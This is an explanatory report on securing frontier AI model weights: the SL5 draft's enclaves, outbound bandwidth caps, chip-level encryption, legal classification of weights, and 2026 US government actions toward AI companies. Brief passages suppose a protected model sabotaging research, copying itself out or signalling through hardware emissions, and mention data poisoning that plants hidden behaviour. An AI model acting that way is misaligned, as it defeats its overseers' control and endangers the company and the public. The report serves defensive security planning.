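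### The attacker and the target

Thiergart and colleagues assume an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of anything publicly known. The attackers can spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation, and can use infrastructure and hidden access that their government has built over decades.

Few targets would justify that much effort. The draft is mainly meant for a company whose models are close to automating all of its AI research, since a rival state would have strong reasons to steal or sabotage such a model.

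This choice of target also makes isolation more practical. RAND's main reason for calling SL5 impossible in 2024 was that companies sell access to their models over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues expect that a model able to automate research will be worth more inside the company than as a product, so the company could run it on a network that customers can't reach. If they are wrong, the company has to keep its best model from its customers or put a second copy on servers outside the enclave. The company also decides which models need SL5 protection, and a company that badly needed revenue could leave a model out.

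The draft protects research code, the data that goes into the models and the answers that come out, as well as weights. An attacker who tampers with training data might plant hidden behaviour in a model, and one who collects enough answers can train an imitation. The model may also be a threat if it tries to sabotage research or copy itself out. The draft treats this as a kind of insider threat but has no specific measures for it yet.

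### A network within a network

The design has an outer network and, inside it, one or more smaller "weight enclaves". The outer network has no connection to the internet or any other outside system. It can join several buildings, including a research office in San Francisco, but every computer on it must be in a guarded area built like a SCIF. The weight enclaves hold the protected models and the machines that need direct access to them, for example to train or run them or examine their inner workings. Each weight enclave must fit in a single facility.

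The two layers allow different rules for code. Suppose a researcher at Fernley, the imaginary AI developer, writes code for a better training method on the outer network and tries it on a small model that doesn't need SL5 protection. If it works, Fernley tests the code, reviews it and adds a cryptographic signature, which shows that nobody has changed the file since. Machines in the weight enclave run only signed code. If the code then fails on the large model, the researcher can't log in and fix it there, because the draft bans live coding sessions inside weight enclaves. The corrected version must be tested and signed again.

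Experiments that a protected model proposes and codes also run outside the enclave, in a confined machine on the outer network, so untested code never shares a computer with valuable weights. Fernley needs separate rules for the two areas because applying the enclave's rules everywhere would drastically slow its research, while under the outer network's rules any careless script could expose the weights.

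New training data still has to come in from outside. It first goes to a physically separate staging area, where software looks for content designed to corrupt a model and people review what the software flags. This is one of the weakest parts of the design. Thiergart and colleagues concede that even the best current detectors aren't good enough against a sophisticated attacker, so Fernley could bring in a poisoned data set even if its network were perfectly isolated.

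### Limiting how fast data can leave

A weight enclave is useful only if some data can leave it, so the draft puts a device at the enclave's edge that physically limits how much can leave per second. This limit takes advantage of the weights' large size, which makes them "uniquely defensible" according to the think tank IAPS in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*.

The time needed to copy a model is its size divided by the speed of the connection. If Fernley's model has a trillion weights stored at 16 bits each, it takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A connection of 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second would carry it out in 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. At 1 megabit per second, a thousand times slower, the same theft would take about 185 days.

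| Outgoing limit | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Most that can leave in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 10.8 terabytes |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 1.08 terabytes |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 108 gigabytes |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 10.8 gigabytes |

Even the slowest of these limits allows more than a billion words of plain text a day. That is enough for human researchers, but thousands of AI agents producing code and experiment logs could use it up. The draft suggests removing a model's reasoning from its answers before they leave, combining results, and moving systems that need a lot of data into the weight enclave.

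The limit on the outbound data rate has to be in hardware so that it still works after every other defense has failed. A hacker who controlled every server in the weight enclave would still have to send the weights out through the same slow connection.

But 185 days isn't long for an attacker who is prepared to spend years. To make the theft take three years, Fernley would need to limit the connection to about 170 kilobits per second. It may not have to go that low if it also monitors the connection. A thief who used all of a 1-megabit-per-second connection would crowd out Fernley's own traffic, and somebody would probably notice on the first day. Using only 5% of it to avoid notice would make the theft take about ten years.

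The thief could also shrink the model first by storing its numbers less precisely. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, describes a general move towards this practice because it saves time and power. Cutting Fernley's weights from 16 bits to 8 would shorten the theft from 185 days to 93, and the stolen model might be almost as good. Fernley should therefore base its limit on the smallest copy worth stealing, rather than on the size of its own file. The NIST draft mentions rate limits as an option for some high-security data centres, but neither it nor the SL5 draft recommends a figure.

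A bandwidth limit does almost nothing to protect algorithmic secrets, because a 50-kilobyte description of a training method would leave in less than half a second even at 1 megabit per second. Fernley would have to protect its methods by isolating the outer network and controlling the people who use it.

### Why the limit hinders training at several sites

AI companies increasingly want to train one model across several data centres, because a single site may not have enough power or cooling. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of Microsoft, which connects distant data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables so they can work together almost in real time.

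In the usual form of this training, each site works on different data and calculates how every weight in the model should change. The sites then combine these changes, called gradients, before continuing. Each weight has one gradient, so a full set is about as large as the model. At 1 megabit per second, Fernley's sites would need half a year for a single exchange. Even at 1 gigabit per second, an exchange would take more than four hours, and a training run may need many thousands of them. Any connection fast enough for this kind of training would also let a thief copy the weights within hours.

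Encryption protects data from someone who taps the cable, but not from someone who has taken over a machine at either end. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure a company can secure a long-distance link against a leading state, even with several encryption devices in a row.

The draft therefore forbids direct network connections between weight enclaves, and anything too large for the outgoing limit has to travel on encrypted drives. The draft gives a speculative example in which sites do reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and exchange their changes by courier once a day. A courier who delivers 2 terabytes a day matches a connection of 185 megabits per second, which is much faster than the capped connection. But the training method would have to cope with sites that diverge for a whole day, and Fernley would be sending very sensitive drives by road every morning.

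Until someone shows that this works, a company that follows the draft needs one site big enough for its largest training run. If it can't get enough electricity at one site, it may have to choose between training a smaller model and accepting a less secure enclave.

### Walls, cables and racks

The guarded areas follow ICD 705, the same government rules as a reading room, but on the scale of a data centre. A company that worries only about theft of its weights and encryption keys can leave out some of these rules that it would need against sabotage or theft of its methods. People enter through two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague. The draft also bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones inside.

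Traffic on the outer network between two sites passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. Cables that carry a weight enclave's traffic out of the guarded area also need a hardened and alarmed conduit, even if the traffic is encrypted. This is stricter than the rule for an ordinary SCIF. Such a conduit is manageable between neighbouring buildings but hardly practical between sites as far apart as Texas and Virginia.

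Inside the weight enclave, the machines that process protected models go in shielded cabinets, which must weaken escaping radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. DAVIS Construction's figure for the walls of a SCIF was 40 decibels. The cabinets provide a second barrier in case the building's own shielding leaks. They also guard against the possibility that an advanced model might learn to send messages by deliberately varying the signals its hardware gives off. Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided whether the cabinets need the full 100 decibels, which matters to a company that may have to buy thousands of them.

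### The company approves its own site

An enclave that follows the SL5 draft is built to a standard comparable to a SCIF's, but it is not legally classified. A government official accredits a SCIF, while the draft gives that job to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager. The draft also replaces "classified information" with a category of information that the company defines, and government clearances with the company's own vetting. The top vetting level uses the word "clearance" but doesn't entitle anyone to see government secrets.

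A company that approves its own site doesn't have to find a government official to do it, a search that can delay a reading room for months. However, the chief security officer works for people who want the training run to start. If an inspector finds a badly sealed wall while billions of dollars' worth of chips sit idle, a government official can refuse to sign, but the company's own officer would be under enormous pressure to approve the site and fix the wall later. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification gives any meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

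### Protection inside the chips

The chips that train AI models, called accelerators, sit in servers that an ordinary processor controls. This controlling part is known as the host. Normally, a hacker who takes over the host can read whatever the accelerator is working on. The draft requires accelerators that keep the weights secret even then, in roughly these steps:

1. The accelerator proves its identity with a key that the manufacturer built into it, and shows that it is running approved software.
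2. The weights arrive in encrypted form. The accelerator blocks the host from the part of memory it is about to use, and only then decrypts them.
3. While it works, it encrypts everything it sends to other accelerators.
4. It encrypts its results before it lets the host read that memory again.

The weights can't stay encrypted during the calculation, so someone who opened a running chip might be able to read them. The draft therefore calls for accelerators that detect tampering, and suggests that they could respond by erasing their secrets.

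An attacker could still steal the weights using only signed code. Suppose one approved operation copies numbers from one part of the memory to another, and a second sends that other part's contents to the host. Both are harmless when they run in the intended order, but a hijacked host could use the first to copy the weights and the second to collect them. Thiergart and colleagues see two promising defences against such "composition attacks". The accelerator could check that operations run only in an approved sequence, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Or the company could merge many small operations into larger ones and verify that these leak nothing, which needs no help from the chip maker but makes more work for the company's engineers.

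A backdoor added to the chips during manufacturing could bypass all of these measures. The draft calls for companies to keep an inventory of their suppliers, look into the suppliers' own suppliers, and inspect critical parts with methods such as X-rays. It also calls for them to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, for instance by checking that a chip rejects unsigned firmware (firmware is the built-in software that starts and controls the chip).

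Testing a sample of chips works well for finding a design fault, because every chip has it, but poorly for finding a few altered chips. If a spy service had tampered with 10 of the 100,000 accelerators in a delivery and Fernley tested 1,000, the sample would have about a 10% chance of including any of the ten. Even then, the test might miss the alteration.

### What today's chips and data centres lack

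When the draft came out, no company could buy everything it called for. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators could protect data during processing, but they relied on a secure area in the host's processor to isolate their memory and check their code, while the draft calls for the accelerator to control both. NVIDIA's protections also weren't designed to stop physical attacks. Newer chips may have closed part of this gap, but security features take years to develop, and a company has to ask for them before the manufacturer finalizes the design.

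Other work on chip security is also at an early stage. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts, ranks protection for data in use fourth in importance among the field's needs and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights eighth. Engineers have yet to design that module. The company OPAQUE has proposed an open standard that would lock weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

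The buildings that house the chips also pose problems. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) compares widely used security standards with how a large training cluster works, and finds that none of the most common ones was designed for it. The six main gaps it identifies are a useful test of the SL5 draft.

| Gap | Why the usual measures fall short | What the SL5 draft adds |
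|---|---|---|
| Internal traffic | Accelerators exchange too much data for ordinary inspection | Encryption between accelerators |
| Management systems | One break-in can spread across the whole cluster | No specific measure yet |
| Hardware and firmware | Many components have to be trusted, and buyers have few suppliers to choose from | Inspections, sample tests, signed firmware |
| Checkpoints | The backups of a training run are also copies of the model | Weight enclaves for protected models |
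| Detection and response | Monitoring can't keep up, and stopping a run is expensive | An outgoing limit that works without detection |
| Stray signals | Standards for unclassified sites rarely ask for enough protection | Shielded rooms and cabinets |

The SL5 draft's lack of a measure for management systems is worrying. Each server contains a small separate computer that lets administrators restart and repair it remotely. According to Guo and Tomlinson, these devices have had many security flaws, and attacks on firmware at this level can survive reinstalling all of the server's software. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating the network that connects these devices as one of the most sensitive in the building. The draft may inherit some protection from the government standards it builds on, but a company shouldn't wait for the next version to isolate this network.

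Repairs are another practical problem. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails every day and sometimes every hour. Replacing a broken part is harder in an enclave than in an ordinary data centre, because the new part needs an inspection and a technician without the top vetting level needs an escort. Fernley would have to keep a stock of inspected parts on site or accept that some of its expensive machines will stay broken for longer.

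In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled whether a weight enclave needs its own racks, room or building, or how to isolate the power and cooling that several guarded areas share. Both questions affect the building's design, so a company that started construction now would have to guess. A separate building is the cautious choice, because Fernley can relax its rules later much more easily than it can alter a finished building.

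The companies are also starting from well below SL5. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026), two unnamed people put both companies at or just below SL3. Mehta's summary, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), puts them below SL3. Either way, they could expect to stop most criminals but not a capable state.

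The SL5 Task Force wants SL5, the highest level, to be possible by 2028 or 2029. Its team is building mock SL5 data centres with frontier companies, according to a profile of one of its engineers on the website of MATS, a research training programme. The target date may still be too late, because the Institute for Security and Technology, which runs the project, thinks that on the current path AI research will probably be automated before anyone reaches SL5. The models that the draft was written for would then be outside an enclave for their first months or years.

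### Three forms of enclave

A company's model can run in an enclave that the company doesn't own. The government could build the site, as IFP proposes, or the company could supply its model to a classified network that the government already uses.

| | Company-run site (SL5 draft) | Government-owned site (IFP plan) | Classified government network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main thing it protects | The company's weights and research | Weights, and some government work | Government data |
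| Who approves its security | The company's security chief | Probably the government | The government |
| Can a company train frontier models there? | Yes, if the site is big enough | Only in the final stage | Not normally |
| Legally classified? | No | The plan doesn't specify | Yes |
| Status in 2026 | Draft standard and mock sites | Proposal | In use |

IFP's plan has three stages. First, government agencies would study whether such a data centre is feasible and whether they could convert an existing one. The Defense Department or the Energy Department would then fund small prototypes that can run models but not train them from scratch. Finally, the government would build full-size facilities with industry, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the facilities but run them through partnerships like those at the Energy Department's national laboratories.

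The prototypes would also provide emergency protection for models that turn out to be dangerous or strategically important after training. This could be useful soon, because a site that only runs models needs far fewer chips than one that trains them. But a model moved there after training will already have been on an ordinary cluster for months, where a foreign intelligence service may have copied it. The company would also have to delete its other copies, because the site would protect only the one stored there.

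The government can test a site much more rigorously than a company can. Nevo wants the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to test strategically important AI systems every three months by attacking them with unpublished software flaws, physical break-ins and the login details of real employees. If a security chief had certified a weak wall, these attackers might well find it. A company could ask for the same tests at its own site, though the agencies might not have enough people to test every company that asks.

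The main drawback for the company is dependence on its landlord. If Anthropic's only training cluster had been in a Defense Department building during its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, the Pentagon would have controlled the company's access to it. A company that moves into such a facility should first get a written right to retrieve its models and keep working there during a dispute. Several rivals might also have to share the site, and each would want protection from the others as well as from China.

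Classified government networks, where Claude ran until early 2026, are the only form of the three already in use. They let officials use a model on secret documents without taking them off the network, and they protect the weights mostly as a side effect. A thief can still try to steal the company's other copies from commercial data centres.

A custom model trained further on classified data is a partial exception, because that version may exist only inside the network. But the original model stays outside, and anyone who steals it gets most of what the company made.

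Partnerships with the government can put a company at greater risk. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* warns that ties between AI companies and the national laboratories spread sensitive data across more organisations, some with weaker security than others. These ties may deter some foreign hackers, because an attack on the company could look like an attack on the nuclear weapons programme, but any attack that did happen could escalate more dangerously for the same reason.

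The deployment of Claude shows that a commercial frontier model can run on an isolated network, which is what IFP's prototypes would do, but it is much weaker evidence that one can be trained there. A finished model needs only occasional updates, while a training run needs a far larger cluster, a steady supply of new data and researchers who change the code during the run.

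## Whether privately made weights can be classified

The US government generally can't classify the weights of a model that a company trained with its own money. Classification follows a 2009 order by President Obama, which covers only information that is "owned by, produced by or for, or is under the control of" the government. The weights would have to meet this condition whether the company wanted a legally classified enclave or the government wanted to impose one.

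The order's other conditions, listed in the Information Security Oversight Office's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), are easier to meet than ownership. An authorized official has to make the decision and be able to describe the damage that disclosure could cause. The information also has to belong to a listed category. The categories include cryptology, the capabilities of systems, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security, and a frontier model could plausibly fall under all three.

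### Applying the test to four cases

Suppose Fernley, the imaginary AI developer, trains a model on its own chips with its investors' money. The government doesn't own the weights and nobody made them for it, so officials would have to argue that it controls them. The order doesn't define control. If the power to regulate something counted as control, the government could classify any product that needs an export licence, and the condition would mean very little.

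The question gets harder if Fernley moves its weights into a government-owned data centre, as Nevo proposed. When the guards and network administrators work for the Energy Department, officials can reasonably argue that the department controls the weights. Fernley should settle who controls them in its contract before it moves them.

The government can classify what it learns about a private model. In June 2026 the White House told several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. If officials found that Fernley's model can break into a certain military radio, they could classify that finding, but the model's weights would stay unclassified.

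A NASA rule covers proposals that the agency declines to fund and can't classify, but would want to classify if they were under government jurisdiction. According to GPO's *Proprietary information* (2011), NASA should normally tell the company why it should protect the idea. Under the rest of the rule, which CustomsMobile reproduces, NASA tells the company to protect the proposal as though it were classified until another agency gives an advisory opinion. The rule is narrow, but it assumes that a private idea stays outside the classification system until the government has jurisdiction over it.

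Unlike privately made weights, weights trained under a government contract are produced for the government. The industrial security rule in the eCFR covers classified information that contractors develop as well as what they receive. If Fernley's staff make something unexpected under a contract and believe it needs classification, they must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

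Mixed funding could cause disputes over whether a model was made for the government. If Fernley spends $2 billion of its own money on a model and the Pentagon then pays $200 million to adapt it, only the adapted version was made for the government. But if the Pentagon pays a tenth of the original training bill, it could claim that the original was also made for the government. A company that wants to sell a model to the public should keep defence money out of the training run that produces it.

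A private model fine-tuned (trained further) on classified data probably becomes classified. Under the eCFR, contractors who "incorporate, paraphrase, restate, or generate in new form" classified information must mark the new material to match the source. Officials wrote this rule with documents in mind, and nobody can read secrets directly from a file of weights. But models sometimes memorise and repeat passages from their training data, so it is safest to assume the weights contain the secrets. One Top Secret report among 100,000 Secret ones would then make the whole file Top Secret, and the file would take the latest declassification date of any document used.

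Fernley's original weights would be unaffected, and Fernley could keep selling access to them. Some fine-tuning methods store all the changes in a small separate file. With those methods, only that file and any model combined with it would have to stay on the classified network.

In the last case, Fernley's researchers discover a method using company money. The method belongs to Fernley, just as privately funded weights do. The order also bars officials from classifying basic research "not clearly related to the national security", though officials could argue that frontier AI research is clearly related.

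If a Fernley researcher reads a classified report on a Chinese training method in a reading room and then writes code that uses the method, the code restates classified information. If Fernley had already found the method independently, its own version should remain unclassified, but Fernley might need dated records to prove that its version came first. This gives Fernley another reason to keep its researchers out of the room.

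### Why the president can't simply change the test

A president could delete the ownership condition without Congress, because it is part of an executive order. That alone wouldn't do much, because the order's sanctions apply to officials and to the government's contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees. A Fernley researcher with no clearance and no government contract has never accepted these rules, so the government would need a statute to silence that person. Three existing kinds of law cover some private information, and Congress could pass a new law.

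#### Patent secrecy orders

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defence agencies can inspect patent applications and have the patent office order an inventor to keep an invention secret, even if the government paid for none of it. An order lasts up to a year in peacetime, but the office can renew it. An inventor under an order can claim compensation. An inventor who publishes anyway can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years.

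The government has used the act against academic cryptography. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order for an encryption device. After protests, the government withdrew the order within months.

These orders are badly suited to AI companies because a company can avoid them by not applying for a patent. Weights are a poor subject for a patent, and developers mostly keep their best training methods as trade secrets. The act could apply to a chip design or a method that a company did want to patent.

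#### Nuclear "restricted data"

The Atomic Energy Act comes closest to classifying private ideas. It covers data about the design of nuclear weapons and the production and use of nuclear material, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because no official has to classify it, whoever worked it out. The 2009 order leaves this system in place.

The government tested the law against *The Progressive*, a political magazine, in 1979. Howard Morland, a journalist without a clearance, had worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews. In March a federal judge barred the magazine from publishing his article. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November.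 No appeals court decided whether the First Amendment allows the government to suppress an idea that a private citizen works out alone.

The act wouldn't cover an ordinary frontier model, but it doesn't address whether the weights of a model that could generate restricted data, such as a working bomb design, are themselves restricted data. Congress or a court would have to decide that.

Hansen's letter is the more useful lesson for AI companies because it shows that a ban on one publisher fails when somebody else finds the same thing. AI developers often make the same discoveries. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic independently discovered weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet.

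#### Export controls

Export controls fit weights much better. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends a technology abroad, no matter who owns it. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

The Biden administration published a rule in January 2025 that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration announced in May, just before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. Officials can also impose a licence requirement on a single company. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes growing use of "is informed" letters, in which the Commerce Department tells one exporter that a particular product now needs a licence.

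But these controls don't keep anything secret from Americans. Fernley could email its weights to every US citizen on its payroll. The rules also generally exempt published information, so they can't be used to pull back weights that a company has already released.

The First Amendment is a bigger obstacle to classifying methods than to classifying weights. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged the licence requirement for publishing encryption code. A federal appeals panel ruled in his favour in 1999, treating source code as speech, but the court agreed to rehear the case and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. Weights are much less like speech than a research paper, which plainly is speech, because they are a trillion numbers that nobody wrote or can read, though a court could disagree.

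#### A new law

Congress could create a category like restricted data for model weights, but it would have to specify which weights the category covers. A threshold based on computing power would be simple, but it would cover more and more models as chips improve. Congress could target the risk more directly with a threshold based on dangerous abilities, but then nobody would know whether the law applied to a model until it had been trained and tested.

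Such a law could also cost the government a lot of money. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A company that could no longer sell its main model would ask for compensation, and investors have valued Anthropic at nearly $1 trillion. The government could argue that it had only regulated the weights and left them in the company's hands, but neither side could be confident of winning.

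### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

In June 2026 the government showed how much control it can take without classifying anything. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 mostly to vetted organisations, according to the German broadcaster DW. Anthropic had given the government an early look. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

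HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the order. It couldn't separate US citizens from its other users, so it turned the two models off worldwide. Its older models stayed available. The order also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from the two models for a time, as Fortune (2026) reported.

The government worried that users could get around the safeguards that stopped Fable from finding software flaws for attackers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it hadn't received detailed written support for the government's position. HSF Kramer calls the government's action the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

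American customers with foreign offices also lost access. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over this. Anthropic chose to negotiate. On 26 June the department let Anthropic offer Mythos to a limited group of vetted users, and on 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. The episode had lasted 18 days. Anthropic also changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship, which would make it easier to obey a similar order without cutting off all users.

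The directive did little of what a classified enclave is meant to do. It restricted who could use the models but did nothing to make the weights harder to steal. It also based access on nationality, whereas a clearance involves at least some review of the individual. An American whom Anthropic had never vetted could in principle have kept access while a trusted Canadian researcher lost it.

The order was much faster than classification, though. No official had to show that the government owned or controlled the weights, and no court ruled on the order before it ended. HSF Kramer points out that the threat of another directive makes the government's "voluntary" reviews of new models hard to refuse. Anthropic's experience may lead companies to accept security demands that the government couldn't easily impose by classifying their work.

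### The NSA's reported plans for cryptography

In December 2026 journalists reported a narrower kind of control, in which the administration asked AI companies to pause work on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials about unexpectedly fast progress in this work. The companies hadn't broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work and use it.

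A Reuters report of 6 December, published as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), relied on two unnamed people. They said that all three companies had paused such research at the NSA's request. Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October, and Google's work had come to a standstill in November. The NSA was also considering three rules:

- People in the AI industry would need government clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
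- The NSA would see any significant code-breaking findings first.
- Companies would limit customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. OpenAI and Anthropic had already said on 5 December that they were restricting what customers could do in this area.

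The NSA's statement of 8 December about working with the companies against foreign spies also responded to these reports. The agency told Lotz that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", but it neither denied asking for a pause nor mentioned the three proposed rules. It didn't immediately reply to a request for further comment, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026).

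Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the government's role and called code-breaking a special case because the government has a strong interest in it. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, thought the plan would fail because foreign companies could do the same research: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." He also doubted whether outsiders could trust an agency that both protects encryption and breaks it. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes him as saying that with the NSA, "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield."

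The objection about foreign research is strong if Chinese models are only about 90 days behind, an estimate one of Reuters' sources mentioned. The pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. But a short delay could be worthwhile if it gives banks and governments time to replace weak encryption. The case for a permanent rule is much weaker, since other models could find the same mathematics once they catch up.

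The legal basis for a clearance rule is also unclear. Cryptology is on the list of subjects that officials can classify, but a company's own discovery still has to pass the ownership test. The NSA could meet that test by paying for the research, since the findings would then be produced for the government. Requiring a first look might also bring part of the work into the classification system. If Fernley sent the NSA a finding and the agency replied with a classified assessment of it, any later paper that drew on the reply would contain classified information. The original finding would not, but Fernley's researchers would have to distinguish it carefully from the agency's assessment.

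One source told Reuters that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work. The order gives them little help. It encourages "authorized holders" to challenge a classification they think is wrong, but someone without a clearance isn't an authorized holder.

### An enclave for one subject

The reported rules would create something like an enclave for cryptography. A few cleared mathematicians might work on an isolated network with its own copy of the model and keep their notes, code and results there. Fernley's biologists and programmers would still use the same model on ordinary computers, and customers would still buy access to it.

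Such an enclave could be far smaller than one for a whole training cluster, but it would protect only the findings. A Chinese agency that stole an ordinary copy of the weights from outside the enclave could remove the model's safeguards, run it with enough computing power and look for the same weaknesses. A subject enclave therefore works best if the company also protects the weights, or if the finding took human insight that the model is unlikely to reproduce.

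It would also be hard to decide which research to cover. A better method for factoring large numbers obviously qualifies. But a general result in number theory might prove relevant to encryption a month after Fernley published it, and by then the researcher may have discussed it with much of the department. Clearances suit projects that start with a known secret, but here nobody knows in advance which experiment will produce one.

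### What legal classification would add

Supporters of classification can point first to harsher criminal penalties. In the United States, spying for a foreign government can lead to life imprisonment, while stealing trade secrets for that government carries up to 15 years. Classification would also make it easier to punish an employee who was careless or leaked a secret without meaning to help another country. These penalties would worry an insider in California much more than a hacker in Beijing, and even the insider already risks a long sentence.

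Government vetting is a better reason to classify the weights. Fernley can check a job applicant's references and criminal record, but it can't search intelligence files for contacts with a foreign service, even if it issues its own "clearances" at a site it accredits itself. Employees with government clearances also have to report many of their foreign contacts and trips. Congress could provide this help without classification by authorising government background checks for people who handle unclassified weights. That would be a much smaller change than making the weights secret, and it would leave Fernley free to decide what to do with its model.

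The last benefit is counterintelligence help, such as warnings about a particular recruiter or tests by government hackers. Agencies have good reason to give more of it to a site that holds official secrets. But the NSA says it already helps AI companies whose weights aren't classified, so a company may be able to get much of this help without giving anything up.

The greatest harm from classifying a company's weights would be to its commercial business. Even people with clearances need a work reason to see classified information, and the order ties this "need-to-know" to "a lawful and authorized governmental function". An engineer who is improving a chatbot for paying customers isn't obviously performing one. If officials classified Fernley's main model, Fernley would need special permission to run its ordinary business or would have to become mostly a government contractor. It might keep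 a separate unclassified model for customers, but that model would not be its best.

Researchers would also lose the freedom to publish, and some of the best ones would leave or never apply. Outsiders would find it harder to check the company's claims. An auditor studying the weights would need a clearance and would have to leave some conclusions out of the public report. If the auditor found that the model deceived its users, officials could be tempted to keep that quiet. The order forbids classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, but people without access would struggle to show that officials had one of these motives. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that large companies and independent experts think even controls on cryptography research would harm national security.

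Fernley could limit these losses by asking the government to classify only what meets the ownership test anyway, such as the results of official tests and versions of the model trained on secret data. The weights could sit in a private enclave built to the same physical standard. Keeping them unclassified would also avoid a timing problem. A frontier model may be out of date within a year, but officials who can't name an earlier date normally mark information for declassification after ten years. Under the order, they must declassify it sooner if it no longer needs protection, though somebody has to review it first.

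## Staffing an enclave and doing research inside it

The legal status of an enclave largely determines who can work in it. Staff at a legally classified site need government clearances, so almost all must be US citizens, and they may wait months for approval. A private site can admit anyone the company trusts, but the company can find out much less about its staff than the government could. Both kinds of enclave need far more staff than a reading room, where five people are enough.

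### How many people an enclave needs

The SL5 Task Force's draft standard gives no staff numbers, so the estimates below are assumptions for Fernley, the imaginary AI developer with 1,000 researchers and a training cluster of 100,000 accelerators. Each post staffed day and night takes five employees, because a week has 168 hours and one employee covers about 34 of them after leave and training.

| Role | Enclave for weights only | Enclave for weights and methods | Assumption |
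|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 40 | 1,000 | Those who handle weights directly, or everyone who knows the methods |
| System and security operators | 40 | 80 | 8 or 16 posts, day and night |
| Hardware technicians | 60 | 60 | 12 posts, day and night, in pairs |
| Guards | 60 | 120 | 12 posts at the data centre, and 12 at a research office |
| Vetting, review of code and data, administration | 30 | 120 | Office hours only |
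| **Total** | **230** | **1,380** | |

The number of technicians needed depends on how often machines break. If a machine fails every hour and a pair of technicians takes two hours to fix it, repairs keep two pairs busy around the clock. With six pairs, that leaves four for maintenance and new equipment.

Some of the experts RAND interviewed wanted to limit weight access to people numbering in the low tens. Fernley could still do that with 230 people on site, because guards and technicians don't need to log in to the machines. But anyone who can touch a server could tamper with it, so Fernley has to vet them too.

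### Clearance times for a large staff

The average Top Secret case takes 243 days, according to ClearanceJobs, with 20 for the paperwork, 97 for the investigation and 126 for the final decision. The average Secret case takes 197 days. Both averages cover every case, while the lower figures DCSA reported earlier cover only the fastest 90%, so the difference doesn't prove that the process has slowed down.

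The government's target for the category that includes Top Secret is 75 days from start to finish, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). DCSA hopes AI will help. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), an official describes AI making "little tiny decisions" and passing the results to a human. But even if the investigation were instant, the average wait would be 146 days, because the other stages take most of the time.

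DCSA's queue is also growing, from 98,000 pending investigations in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). Several hundred applicants from Fernley would have to wait in that queue, though they would add little to it.

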